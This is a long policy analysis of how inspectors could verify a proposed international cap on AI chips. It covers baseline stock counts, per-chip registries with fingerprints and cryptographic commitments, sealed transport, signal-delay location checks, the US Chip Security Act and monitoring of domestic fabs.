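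Inspectors can check the chip makers' figures against the number of parts used. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that Taiwan's TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory, and that only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. An H100 uses five stacks of this memory, so if the three companies shipped 10 million stacks for H100s, Nvidia could not have made more than 2 million. Epoch AI estimates how much advanced chip, memory and packaging capacity four large designers used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. This method could expose a large unreported production run, but it wouldn't show which country the chips went to. Manufacturers also lose some chips in assembly, and an uncertainty of 2 percentage points in the loss rate would amount to 40,000 chips out of 2 million.

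Customs records are the least helpful because AI chips often cross borders inside servers, and the form may list the shipment's value and weight but not the number of chips.

Company accounts also help verify how many chips commercial owners have. Epoch AI tests estimates of Meta's and Microsoft's purchases by checking whether the implied spending on Nvidia chips is a plausible share of each company's capital spending. The test works less well for Amazon, which also spends heavily on warehouses. It would fail for a defense ministry, which does not report to shareholders and can classify its budget.

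### What public estimates can account for

Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million chips worldwide and match 15.7 million of them to an owning company. They attribute 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them smaller known companies and some unknown. They expect that researchers could trace much of this remainder, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, or about 100 times the quantity of concern set for Country A alone.

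The figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, and that Chinese companies hold just over 5 percent. Both shares fit a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. An inspector with a list of serial numbers would need the number of physical chips, which can be quite different. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

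Even for the 15.7 million, researchers have not traced individual chips to their owners. Epoch AI mostly estimates how many chips a designer sold, then divides them among customers using company statements, analysts' reports and capital spending. For 2025, it raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue from about 11 percent to about 13 percent because Meta's spending had grown. Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world total, or at least 12 million H100-equivalents. If Nvidia sold half of those in 2025, the adjustment assigned about 120,000 H100-equivalents to Meta instead of other owners.

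The totals are uncertain as well. Most of the 90 percent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, or roughly 1.5 times in either direction from the central estimate. The same uncertainty would put Country A's total between 1.3 million and 3 million chips. Inspectors may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing only 15 percent of the stock, although that project looked only for large sites.

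These estimates are for the end of 2025. Epoch AI finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that rate it would have approached 60 million H100-equivalents by late November 2026. Public estimates can show whether a declaration is wildly wrong, but an inspectorate trying to find 10,000 chips needs the companies' own records, so the agreement has to give it the right to see them.

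### How far back the count must go

If the cap were just above the H20, the count would have to start in 2020. Nvidia released the A100 that year, with a total processing performance of 4,992, about twice the H20's. The V100, released in 2017, scores about 2,000 and would qualify as a capped chip on speed. Public data don't reach back to 2020, since Epoch AI's estimates begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers.

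If capacity has grown 3.3 times a year, chips more than three years old provide less than 3 percent of the total 20.2 million H100-equivalents, but 3 percent is still around 600,000. The agreement's drafters similarly argue, against plans to monitor only new chips, that the risk depends on how many unmonitored chips there are, not on their share of the stock.

How long chips last is disputed. Epoch AI says only that AI hardware generally lasts several years, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. Large cloud companies usually write off their servers over five or six years, while the investor Michael Burry has argued that two or three years is more realistic. Both figures estimate when a chip stops being worth its cost, but a military that can't legally buy new uncapped chips will keep old ones running much longer than a cloud company would.

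The balance depends on the failure rate because each unrecorded failure looks like a hidden chip. While Meta was training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed about half of them to faulty GPUs or their memory. If every one of those faults had destroyed a chip, the annual failure rate would have been about 9 percent. The real rate is probably lower, since technicians can often fix a fault by restarting or repairing the machine. For Country A's 2,000,000 chips, the difference between a 1 percent and a 9 percent failure rate is 160,000 chips a year. An unscrupulous ministry could claim the higher rate to explain almost any gap in the count.

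Inspectors should ask for the broken chips themselves. Under the draft agreement, governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify that they were destroyed, which would give owners a reason to search their storerooms. Chips that went to a recycler in 2024 can't be recovered, so the balance will always include some losses that Country A can't prove.

### Buying before the deadline

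Every military would learn from negotiations over a cap which chips will soon be hard to get. The draft agreement puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each, so a stock of 10,000 would cost about $310 million before servers and cooling. A large defense ministry could afford that as insurance. It could buy the chips through contractors and leave them in boxes, where they would draw no power and give off no heat.

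A backdated cut-off would reduce the reward for buying chips during the talks. Suppose talks began in January 2027 and the agreement took effect in June 2028. The agreement could use Country A's stock on the day before talks began as the baseline and update that figure from suppliers' records. If the agreement gave the military two years to phase out uncapped chips, that grace period could apply only to chips it held on the earlier date. The military would have to remove any uncapped chips it bought during the talks immediately.

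This rule changes what the military may keep, but it doesn't help anyone find chips that the military has hidden. It also works best if records from before the cut-off are honest, and some buyers have had a reason to disguise purchases since October 2022, when the United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. An earlier cut-off would avoid that problem, but nearly the whole stock would then have to be reconstructed from later sales. At the growth rate that Epoch AI estimates, capacity in October 2022 was less than 3 percent of what it was at the end of 2025. An easier first step, even before any talks, would be for governments to order chip makers and server companies to keep their sales records.

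The parties could also exchange figures while still negotiating, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed in December 1987, came with data current as of November 1, and the figures attached to START I were ten months old when it was signed in July 1991. Each side could compare the other's numbers with its own intelligence before the treaty bound it. For chips, the draft agreement's staged plan has the United States and China make limited declarations of their hardware early on, and later exchange data center locations and capacities confidentially each year. Baker's history supports this gradual approach, since the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones.

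A state that understates its stock in an early exchange has to repeat the lie in every later one, while suppliers' records of new deliveries keep accumulating. But a rival that learns how many chips Country A has may buy more before the cut-off. Chips can also leave the country before anyone counts them. In 1990, East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type that the 1987 treaty banned. The Soviet Union had supplied them before the treaty and left them out of the data it exchanged. Country A could likewise move uncapped chips to an ally, so the declaration should cover chips that a party owns or controls abroad and chips that it transferred in the previous few years.

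### What to do with the military's uncapped chips

Suppose Country A's army is asked about the 40,000 missing chips and admits that it has 8,000 of them. It bought them before a rule prohibited it, so it has done nothing wrong, but it can't keep them in the exempted defense pool.

Moving the army's existing chips to monitored civilian data centers would waste the least money. Under the draft agreement, owners may keep their chips in a monitored facility and use them remotely, so the army could still run unclassified work on them. But the chips would remain in Country A in working order, and the army could seize them back if the agreement collapsed. It could also hand over old or broken chips and keep the good ones. Before accepting a chip, inspectors should switch it on, test its speed and match its serial number with the supplier's record.

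Sealed storage is more acceptable to a military that thinks it may need the chips again. Inspectors would lock the chips in a warehouse under seals and cameras. Installing a cluster can take weeks or months, so a broken seal should give some warning, but it wouldn't get the chips back. In December 2002, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras from about 8,000 spent fuel rods, expelled the inspectors, and later extracted the plutonium.

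Baker suggests that a long enough storage period could leave chips unusable or obsolete before anyone destroys them. That possibility is less reassuring if the agreement limits training by the number of operations, because an H100 that survives storage will do as many operations a second in 2032 as it does now, and better algorithms could make those operations more valuable.

Destroying the chips removes them for good. The 8,000 chips would be worth about $250 million at 2025 prices, and the army would ask why it should destroy them if its rival had declared none. Baker proposes that inspectors attend the destruction and leave cameras running when they are away, in case a state falsely reports melting its chips. The army should not destroy the chips on its own before inspectors arrive, even in good faith. Iraq secretly destroyed much of its banned weaponry in 1991 without United Nations inspectors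 present, and for years could not prove that it had.

Conversion would turn each uncapped chip into a capped one. A manufacturer can design a chip to meet a limit, as Nvidia did with the H20, but restricting a finished chip is harder. If the restriction is in software, the owner may be able to remove it. In 2021, Nvidia limited how fast one of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, but within weeks it accidentally released a driver that lifted the limit. The agreement's drafters also doubt that the security of current AI chips would withstand a government's efforts to defeat it.

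A physical change, such as permanently disabling part of the processor, would be harder to reverse, but inspectors would probably need the manufacturer to confirm that it had worked. The army of a rival of the United States would be unlikely to send chips that had done classified work back to an American manufacturer.

The best compromise may be to store the chips under seal and set a fixed date for destroying them. The military would still have them as insurance for the first year or two, when it trusts the agreement least. Both sides would have to destroy the same share of their declared chips on the same schedule. Otherwise, the side with more chips could wait for the other to finish.

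### South Africa's uranium accounts

The IAEA has already had to reconstruct a secret military program's past production in South Africa. South Africa had built six nuclear weapons by 1989. It dismantled them, joined the NPT in July 1991 and sent the agency its first inventory of nuclear material that October.

To decide whether the inventory was complete, inspectors had to work out how much highly enriched uranium South Africa could have made. They used the operating records of its enrichment plants to compare the uranium that went in with the product and waste that came out. At first the figures for the pilot plant, which had made the weapons material, did not balance. After further work on its records, the agency concluded in September 1993 that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the declared amount, given the uncertainties in old data. That took about two years.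 The agency did not reach the broader conclusion that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use until around 2010.

The reconstruction could show how much material there was, but not what it had been used for. In September 1992, the agency reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. Six months later, President F. W. de Klerk revealed the six weapons. The inventory hadn't exposed them because South Africa had already melted down their uranium and put it in the declared stock. A chip baseline would also fail to show past use. An army could train a model on uncapped chips, surrender every chip before the cut-off, and pass the count while keeping the model.

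South Africa was in several ways an easier case than Country A would be. It had a small number of enrichment plants, and the one that made weapons material had closed in 1990, so the total was no longer changing. The government had given up its weapons and wanted other countries to believe that it had, so it let inspectors see sites and records beyond those it was obliged to show. Country A's chips would be spread across many buildings and owners, a fab would still be running, and the army would hope to keep its secrets. Chips are easier to count than uranium, so the counting might go faster. But an inspectorate should expect to revise Country A's baseline for years after day 120, and the agreement should let it correct the figures without treating every late discovery as a violation.

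## Registering each chip and following it to the defense site

After the baseline count, the inspectorate has to open a record for every new AI chip and keep it current until the chip is destroyed. Two kinds of fraud could defeat this registry. In the civilian stock, an owner could send an uncapped chip away and leave a substitute with the same number in its place. At a defense site, the army could bring in an uncapped chip under a capped chip's number. To prevent both, the registry has to tie each number to one physical chip. A missing capped chip matters much less, since the army may own capped chips up to the ceiling on its pool.

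### What a record contains

Baker's hypothetical agreement obliges states to report each chip's identifier, technical specifications and location. A registry that also serves a defense exemption needs a few more fields. The record for one of Country A's capped chips, number 981, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Printed serial number, public key, reference fingerprints |
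| Chip type | Model and version |
| Maker | The fab, and the plant that packaged the chip |
| Test result | Processing performance 2,368; memory 96 gigabytes; link speed; laboratory and date |
| Holder | The ministry or contractor that answers for the chip |
| Site code | D3 |
| Status | In transit, stored, installed, broken or destroyed |
| Transfer history | Every earlier holder, with dates and signatures |

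The test result should include measured values, not just a pass, so that if the parties later lower the cap, they can identify the chips above the new limits without retesting all 50,000. The site code stands for an address that only a few officials can look up, so a leaked copy of the registry would not reveal D3's location.

The transfer history has to be permanent. A clerk who enters the wrong site should add a correction and leave the original entry visible, because a state that can overwrite old entries can falsify its records just before an inspection.

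### Proving which chip is which

A printed serial number costs almost nothing, and inspectors can read it with the power off, which a military will like. But it is easy to copy because it is usually on the circuit board or its cover, where a technician can engrave a capped chip's number on an uncapped chip's hardware. Inspectors would notice if they saw the same number twice, but the military could prevent that by destroying the capped chip.

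A cryptographic key is harder to copy. The maker stores a secret number inside the chip and publishes a matching public key, which goes into the registry. An inspector sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with the secret number, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key. But anyone who extracts the secret number can make another device give the same answers. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its key system to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. They suggest that an attacker might recover keys with tools such as focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes. A large army has physical access to its chips and can afford these tools. Keys from Country A's own fab would be weaker still, because the fab installs them and could keep copies.

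A fingerprint relies on tiny manufacturing differences between chips of the same model. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) used such differences to tell individual graphics chips apart through a web browser. Its program gave a slow task to one of the chip's execution units, the small processors that share its work, while the other units returned an answer at once. The total time then depended on that one unit, and repeating the test for each unit built a profile of the chip.

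Tee and Happel developed a way to fingerprint data-center chips. Their program makes the processors inside a chip race to add one to a shared counter and records the order in which they do so, which differs from chip to chip. The inspector supplies a number, called a seed, that determines which threads take part and how long each one waits. Every seed produces a different fingerprint, so nobody can replay an old one.

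They tested the program by running it ten times with each of two seeds on each of 24 rented H200s, for a total of 480 runs. Eight of every ten runs served as the registered reference and the other two as the later check. The program identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from a single check, and every time when it could use the better match from two checks.

The test covered only 24 chips, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its perfect score extends down to 98.5 percent. An error rate of 1.5 percent would mean 750 wrong results among Country A's 50,000 capped chips. Tee and Happel expect that a larger population would need more fingerprints per chip. They haven't yet shown that a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts and temperature changes, or that an attacker couldn't simulate a chip quickly enough to fake its fingerprint. Inspectors using a registry would have a slightly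 easier task than the one in the experiment, since they would only need to check whether a chip matches the record claimed for it.

Registering each chip would take about 23 minutes on the test bench. Each seed can be used for only one check, so monthly checks over five years would use 60 seeds, and each seed would need eight reference runs of 2.9 seconds.

The inspectorate would also have to guard the unused seeds, because anyone who stole them could run them on the chip in advance, save the answers and move the chip. The MIT AI Hardware Program (2026) describes outside storage of fingerprint secrets as a general weakness of such schemes and reports that MIT engineers have found a way to avoid it. Their method is applied during manufacturing, so it would not help with chips that already exist.

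Fingerprints also raise an access problem, because the chip has to run an outsider's program. At D3, the army could wipe one machine at a time, disconnect it and let inspectors test it in an empty room. A chip that no longer works can't produce a fingerprint.

The registry should hold all three identifiers. The army could engrave a false number in minutes but would need a good laboratory to extract a key. Nobody has published a way to copy Tee and Happel's fingerprint, although few people have had reason to try.

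### One capped chip, from test to destruction

Suppose chip 981 goes from a packaging plant to D3, runs there for a few years, fails and is shredded. Each step should leave a record with at least two signatures, so that no one can make a false entry alone.

| Step | Record | Who signs | What a break looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Measured speed, memory and link speed | Laboratory and inspector | The chip exceeds the cap, or differs from others of its type |
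| Registration | New entry with all identifiers | Maker and inspectorate | The number or fingerprint is already in the registry |
| Shipment | Seal number, route, expected arrival | Sender and carrier | A late crate or a damaged seal |
| Receipt | Time of arrival, condition of the seal, chips counted | Site officer and inspector | A chip too few, or one that doesn't match its record |
| Installation | Status changes from stored to installed | Site officer and technician | Chips stay in storage for months without a reason |
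| Repair | The failed chip's number and its replacement's | Technician and site officer | A replacement goes in and no failed chip comes out |
| Destruction | Photographs, weight and number | Site officer and inspector | The scrap doesn't match the chip in the record |

The United States already has a rule that resembles the first step. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing, case by case, licences to sell chips of the H200's class to China. The chips had to have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, at 15,824 and 4,800. An independent laboratory in the United States had to confirm the chips' performance before export. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the chips did not go directly from Taiwan, where they are made, to China.

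An H200 would be far too fast for the exempted defense pool if the cap were just above the H20. But drafters could borrow the American rule's principle that someone other than the seller must measure the chip before it leaves. A rival of the United States would not accept an American laboratory's word, so the agreement would need a laboratory that both sides trust, or two laboratories that test the same chips. There has also been little experience with the American rule to learn from. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia said on its autumn earnings call that it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

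The laboratory should measure what the chip can do at its highest settings, because a maker could use software to slow a fast chip for the test. If each test took half an hour, 100 test benches running day and night could check all 50,000 chips in about ten days. The tests can't show whether any chips were left out, so the inspectors at the fab have to make sure that every chip is sent for testing.

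Inspectors register each chip right after the test, while it is still on the bench and they can take its fingerprints. They then pack it in a crate with others and seal the crate. A good seal must be hard to copy as well as hard to open. For missile verification, Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed a tag made of reflective particles scattered in clear plastic. Photographing the pattern under lights from several angles would show whether anyone had replaced the tag.

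*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires 14 days' notice, which inspectors could use to check the seal and decide whether to travel with the crate. Baker suggests video surveillance throughout transit. The crate could also carry a tracker. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports that American authorities have secretly put trackers in selected shipments they thought smugglers might divert. A tracker on a crate bound for a defense site would have to be disclosed, and the driver would hand it back at the gate.

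If the army replaced its whole pool every three years, it would receive about 16,700 chips a year. With two weeks of travel, about 640 would be in transit at any moment, well below the 10,000 H100-equivalents that inspectors are trying to detect. The danger in transit is that someone could open a crate and replace the capped chips with uncapped ones, so inspectors should match each chip to its record when the crate arrives.

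Inspectors will not be present for every delivery, so Baker would also require sites to keep chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them. Without that rule, a site manager could explain any missing chip by claiming it had just been shipped. Baker borrows the idea from the IAEA's mailbox declarations. Under that system, a plant operator promptly files details of each delivery in a form that nobody can alter later, and keeps the material on site long enough for inspectors to make unannounced visits. Baker does not say how long the minimum period for chips should be. If nobody may file the 14-day notice for an onward move until the chip has arrived, that notice alone sets a minimum of two weeks.

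Installation is recorded in the least detail, because the army will not want to say which rack a chip went into. Changing the chip's status in the registry to "installed" is enough. Inspectors should still ask about a site that keeps thousands of chips in storage, since the army might be holding them for use elsewhere.

Repair is the busiest step. A failure rate of 1 percent a year would mean 500 failed chips in the defense pool, about ten a week, while 9 percent would mean about 86 a week. No army will wait 14 days for each replacement, so the agreement could let every site keep a small stock of tested spares. A technician would have to put the failed chip in a sealed box before installing a spare. If the army sent a chip out for repair, the inspectorate should treat it as new and test it again when it came back, because the repair shop may have moved the silicon to a board with a different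 printed number or put different silicon on the original board.

Under the draft agreement, a broken chip counts as working until inspectors have seen it destroyed. This rule matters most for uncapped chips in the civilian stock. An owner could hand in a wrecked gaming card with an H100's number on it and keep the H100. A dead chip can't produce a fingerprint or sign messages, so inspectors would have to rely on the printed number and on the size and layout of the silicon, which an X-ray can show. At D3, the army could shred chips on its own premises, with inspectors watching, so that no classified hardware leaves. The registry keeps chip 981's record with the status "destroyed", so if anyone presents that number again, inspectors know it is false.

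### Committing to a list without showing it

The army may accept all of this and still refuse to give a rival a list of what is at each site. In 2019 the researchers Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a way around the same problem in nuclear arms control, using North Korea as their example. A state would declare all its sites and weapons at the start in a cryptographic escrow, which fixes the contents without revealing them. It would then disclose the list piece by piece as inspections and negotiations progressed.

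The escrow can use a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and even the smallest change to the text gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code, or to work back from a code to the text.

Suppose Country A had only four chips at two sites. It writes one line for each chip, adds a random number to the line and computes the code. The codes below are invented and shortened from the usual 64 characters.

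| Line | Random number | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Chip 417, capped, D1 | 83920174 | 9f3a |
| Chip 418, capped, D1 | 11750632 | 27c1 |
| Chip 981, capped, D3 | 60418859 | e05b |
| Chip 982, capped, D3 | 47203316 | 6d88 |

Country A then hashes the codes in pairs. The two D1 codes together give b412, the two D3 codes give 50ae, and those two results give c7d9. Country A hands its rival only c7d9.

Months later, inspectors visit D3 and ask about chip 981. Country A shows them that chip's line and random number, along with the codes 6d88 and b412. The inspectors hash the line and get e05b. They combine it with 6d88 to get 50ae, and combine that with b412 to get c7d9, which matches the code their government already holds. They now know that the line was on the original list, but have learned nothing about the chips at D1. If Country A had changed a single digit of the line after handing over c7d9,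 the final codes would not have matched. For 50,000 chips, Country A would show 16 codes with each line, because 16 rounds of pairing can cover up to 65,536 lines.

The long random number on each line keeps a rival from guessing the line's contents. Without it, a rival who had the maker's list of 100,000 serial numbers and knew the five site codes would have only 500,000 possible lines to try, and an ordinary computer could hash them all in about a second.

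The escrow only stops Country A from changing its hidden list later, so the list can still be false. If inspectors found a sixth building full of chips, Country A could not claim to have declared them, because the list would have no line for them. Adding lines for the secret building in advance wouldn't help a military hide uncapped chips, since an honest line would be evidence of the violation, and the chips would fail the first speed test if the line called them capped.

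A different kind of commitment would let the rival check the ceiling on the whole pool without learning the size of any site. Country A hides each site's count *m* with a random number *r*:

commitment = 4^m × 9^r, keeping only the remainder after division by 23

Suppose D1 holds 3 racks and has the random number 5, while D2 holds 4 racks and has the random number 2. Their commitments are 6 and 13. The rival multiplies these to get 78, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. Country A announces a total of 7 racks and the sum of its random numbers, also 7. The rival calculates 4^7 × 9^7, gets the same remainder, and accepts the total without learning how the racks are divided between the sites. Anyone could break this toy version by trying every number up to 23, so real systems replace 23 with a number hundreds of digits long. Country A would also have to prove that none of the hidden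 counts is negative. Otherwise it could invent a site with minus 2 racks to cancel out 2 racks it wanted to hide.

Chips move more often than missile sites, so Country A would have to issue new commitments regularly, perhaps with each of the 90-day updates in the draft agreement.

### Who keeps the registry

Each state would reveal the least by keeping its own registry. The US Defense Department already has one for its equipment. Since 2004 it has required suppliers to mark most items that cost $5,000 or more with a machine-readable code containing a unique identifier, and to enter them in a central database. A $31,000 chip is well above that threshold. But AI chips often arrive eight to a server, and a supplier can register the server as one item. A technician could then replace every chip in it without changing the record.

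The department built its database to keep track of its own property, and no foreign government can check it. The department failed every annual department-wide audit from 2018, when they began, through 2025, partly because it could not fully account for its property. Even an honest military's registry would therefore contain many errors, and a rival would struggle to tell them from fraud.

Under New START, the United States and Russia kept parallel records of every long-range missile and heavy bomber, each with a unique identifier. They exchanged full databases twice a year and, in between, sent each other more than 25,000 notifications of movements and other changes. If two states kept a chip registry this way, each entry would need both governments' signatures, and neither could alter a record alone. Either one could also hold up the other's deliveries by refusing to sign, so an entry should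 take effect automatically if nobody objects within the 14-day notice period.

A chip registry would have to cover far more items than New START, which limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers. Country A alone has more than 2,000,000 chips, and most belong to companies that would not want a foreign government to know their stock and customers. An international body would be better suited to hold those records, and it could also serve smaller states that have no bilateral deal. The IAEA has held confidential reports from its members for decades. However, a single database of the world's AI chips would be a prime target for spies, and a great power will not rely on an agency it can't check for its security. The draft agreement therefore has a technical body coordinate verification but gives special weight to independent checks by the United States and China.

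Splitting the records would suit the exemption best. The international body would keep the civilian registry, and the two governments would hold the defense pool's commitments directly, opening individual entries when inspectors visit.

### Checking location by signal delay

For civilian chips, the inspectorate could check the site code remotely. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge over the internet and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

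greatest possible distance = speed of light × (response time − computing time) ÷ 2

Suppose the answer takes 5 milliseconds to arrive and the chip needs 1 millisecond to compute it. That leaves 4 milliseconds for the round trip, or 2 each way. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the chip is at most 600 kilometers from the server. It is probably within 400, because signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of that speed. A cheater can make the chip seem farther away by adding delay, but can't make it seem nearer. Each server's limit defines a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles from servers in different places overlap.

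Timing a chip's replies can't locate it if a decoy answers in its place. An owner could send an H100 abroad and leave behind a cheap device with the H100's extracted key. Tee and Happel therefore want to combine location checks with fingerprints, but their fingerprinting program takes about 2.9 seconds to run. An owner who overclocked the chip to run it 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 kilometers of fiber. Tee and Happel recognize this problem. A usable fingerprint would have to run at a very steady speed that nobody could improve.

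Even if the chip's responses are genuine, the method gives only a rough location. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with that radius covers about 3,200 square kilometers, an area larger than Luxembourg. The check could show that a chip sold to Malaysia is no longer there, but not that it had moved from a company's data center to an army building across town, which is the kind of diversion that matters for a defense exemption.

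Location verification is still useful for the civilian stock, where chips run constantly on connected networks and the inspectorate has millions of them to watch. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that regulators could compare chips' responses with a registry of chip locations to detect any that have moved since installation. If a chip stops responding, inspectors have a reason to visit.

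None of this works for chips in storage, because a chip without power can't respond. It also works badly at secret sites, because militaries keep their classified machines off the internet, and responding to a rival's server would reveal roughly where each machine was. Inspectors couldn't treat a missing response as suspicious when the whole defense pool is designed not to respond, and a hidden uncapped chip would never respond either. Inspectors have to rely on seals, visits and the minimum holding period there.

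By the end of 2026, companies had begun to use the method. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays.

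TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the software can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically only on the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin. The H100, H200 and H20 are from the older Hopper generation, so the software could not confirm the identity of the chips in Country A's pool this way. Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how it will check locations during audits.

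A rival government would also object that the data go to a service run by Nvidia, an American company. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, though the company denies that there are any. An agreement would need timing servers and software that both sides had examined.

### The Chip Security Act

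The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require tracking of exported chips. Members introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Supporters then sought to attach it to the annual defense bill. Eastland reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee leader whose consent they needed, agreed on December 3. The measure had not become law in early December 2026, but it probably will, because the defense bill has passed every year for more than half a century.

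Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered for the defense bill in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The department could accept location checks by signal, periodic audits at the customer's site, or statements from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. The amendment rules out mandatory kill switches and any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. Eastland writes that the bills changed only minimally before December.

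In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's November 30 announcement makes his account easier to believe. Cost also seems a weak objection. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports a September CSET finding that signal checks would be the cheapest option, and also reports that they would be the hardest to evade.

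The audits are the weaker choice. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, which would give a cheater time to move chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman admits having no legal background, but Baker draws a similar lesson from nuclear inspections and recommends visits at random times and on short notice.

The most useful part of Huizenga's text for a future agreement may be a minor clause that would let the Commerce Department record the location and current user of each chip the text covers, and demand the necessary information from designers, manufacturers, sellers and shippers. Inspectors could compare a foreign army's declaration with the resulting national registry of exported chips. But the text exempts chips inside the United States, so China couldn't use the registry to check what the Pentagon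 holds at home. The registry would also omit chips made in Country A's own fab.

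## Monitoring domestic chip fabrication

A chip from Country A's own fab leaves no foreign sales record for inspectors to compare with the declaration. The fab, the packaging company and the ministry that buys the chip all answer to one government, which can order them to keep matching false books. Evidence about these chips has to come from inside the fab or from its foreign suppliers.

Baker distinguishes three ways a state could make chips in secret. A declared fab could underreport its output or run undeclared machines, or the state could build a secret fab.

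### From wafer to finished chip

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimeters across. Over roughly three months, machines in the fab build dozens of patterned layers on the wafer, using lithography (printing with light) to draw each pattern. This produces a grid of identical rectangles called dies. Technicians test the dies, saw the wafer apart and discard the failures. A packaging plant then mounts each working logic die, the part that computes, beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. A final test measures the finished chip's speed.

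| Stage | What inspectors can count | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wafer | Discs, usually 25 to a carrier | About five large companies, plus newer Chinese ones |
| Lithography | Wafers passing through each machine | ASML alone for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines; ASML and Nikon for the best older type |
| Logic die | Good and rejected dies | The fab itself |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stacks | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, with Chinese companies starting |
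| Packaging | Finished packages | TSMC for most advanced AI chips; several others on a smaller scale |
| Final test | Chips with a measured speed and their own number | The packaging plant or a contractor |

Inspectors can count wafers from the start of fabrication, but they can't count AI chips until packaging, when memory is attached to the dies. Nobody knows whether a die works until it is tested. The registry record opens when the chip leaves the factory after its final test, so an army that wants a chip without a record has to take it before then.

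*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors tracking chips through their supply chain over searching for secret data centers, partly because the chain is so narrow. If a state has its own fab, the chain is narrow only at the stages the state can't perform itself. If Country A buys its memory and lithography machines abroad, foreign suppliers' records still provide some evidence of its output. If it makes both itself, those records provide very little.

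Even a perfect count of dies at the fab would not distinguish capped from uncapped chips if Country A made both from the same die and set their limits after fabrication. Nvidia's H20 is widely understood to be an H100 die with parts switched off. The agreement should require capped chips to have their own die, which could not exceed the cap even with every part switched on.

### How few wafers it takes

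The number of dies that fit on a wafer depends on the wafer's diameter *d* and the area *S* of each die:

dies per wafer ≈ π × (d ÷ 2)² ÷ S − π × d ÷ √(2S)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, so the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies per wafer.

Many of these dies have defects. If defects fall at random, the share of dies with none is:

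share without defects = e^(−defects per square centimeter × die area)

At 0.09 defects per square centimeter, a good result for an advanced process, 48 percent of the dies are good, or about 30 per wafer. Secretly making 10,000 chips that match the speed of an H100 would take about 330 wafers. If Country A's fab processes 10,000 wafers a month, that is less than 0.3 percent of a year's output.

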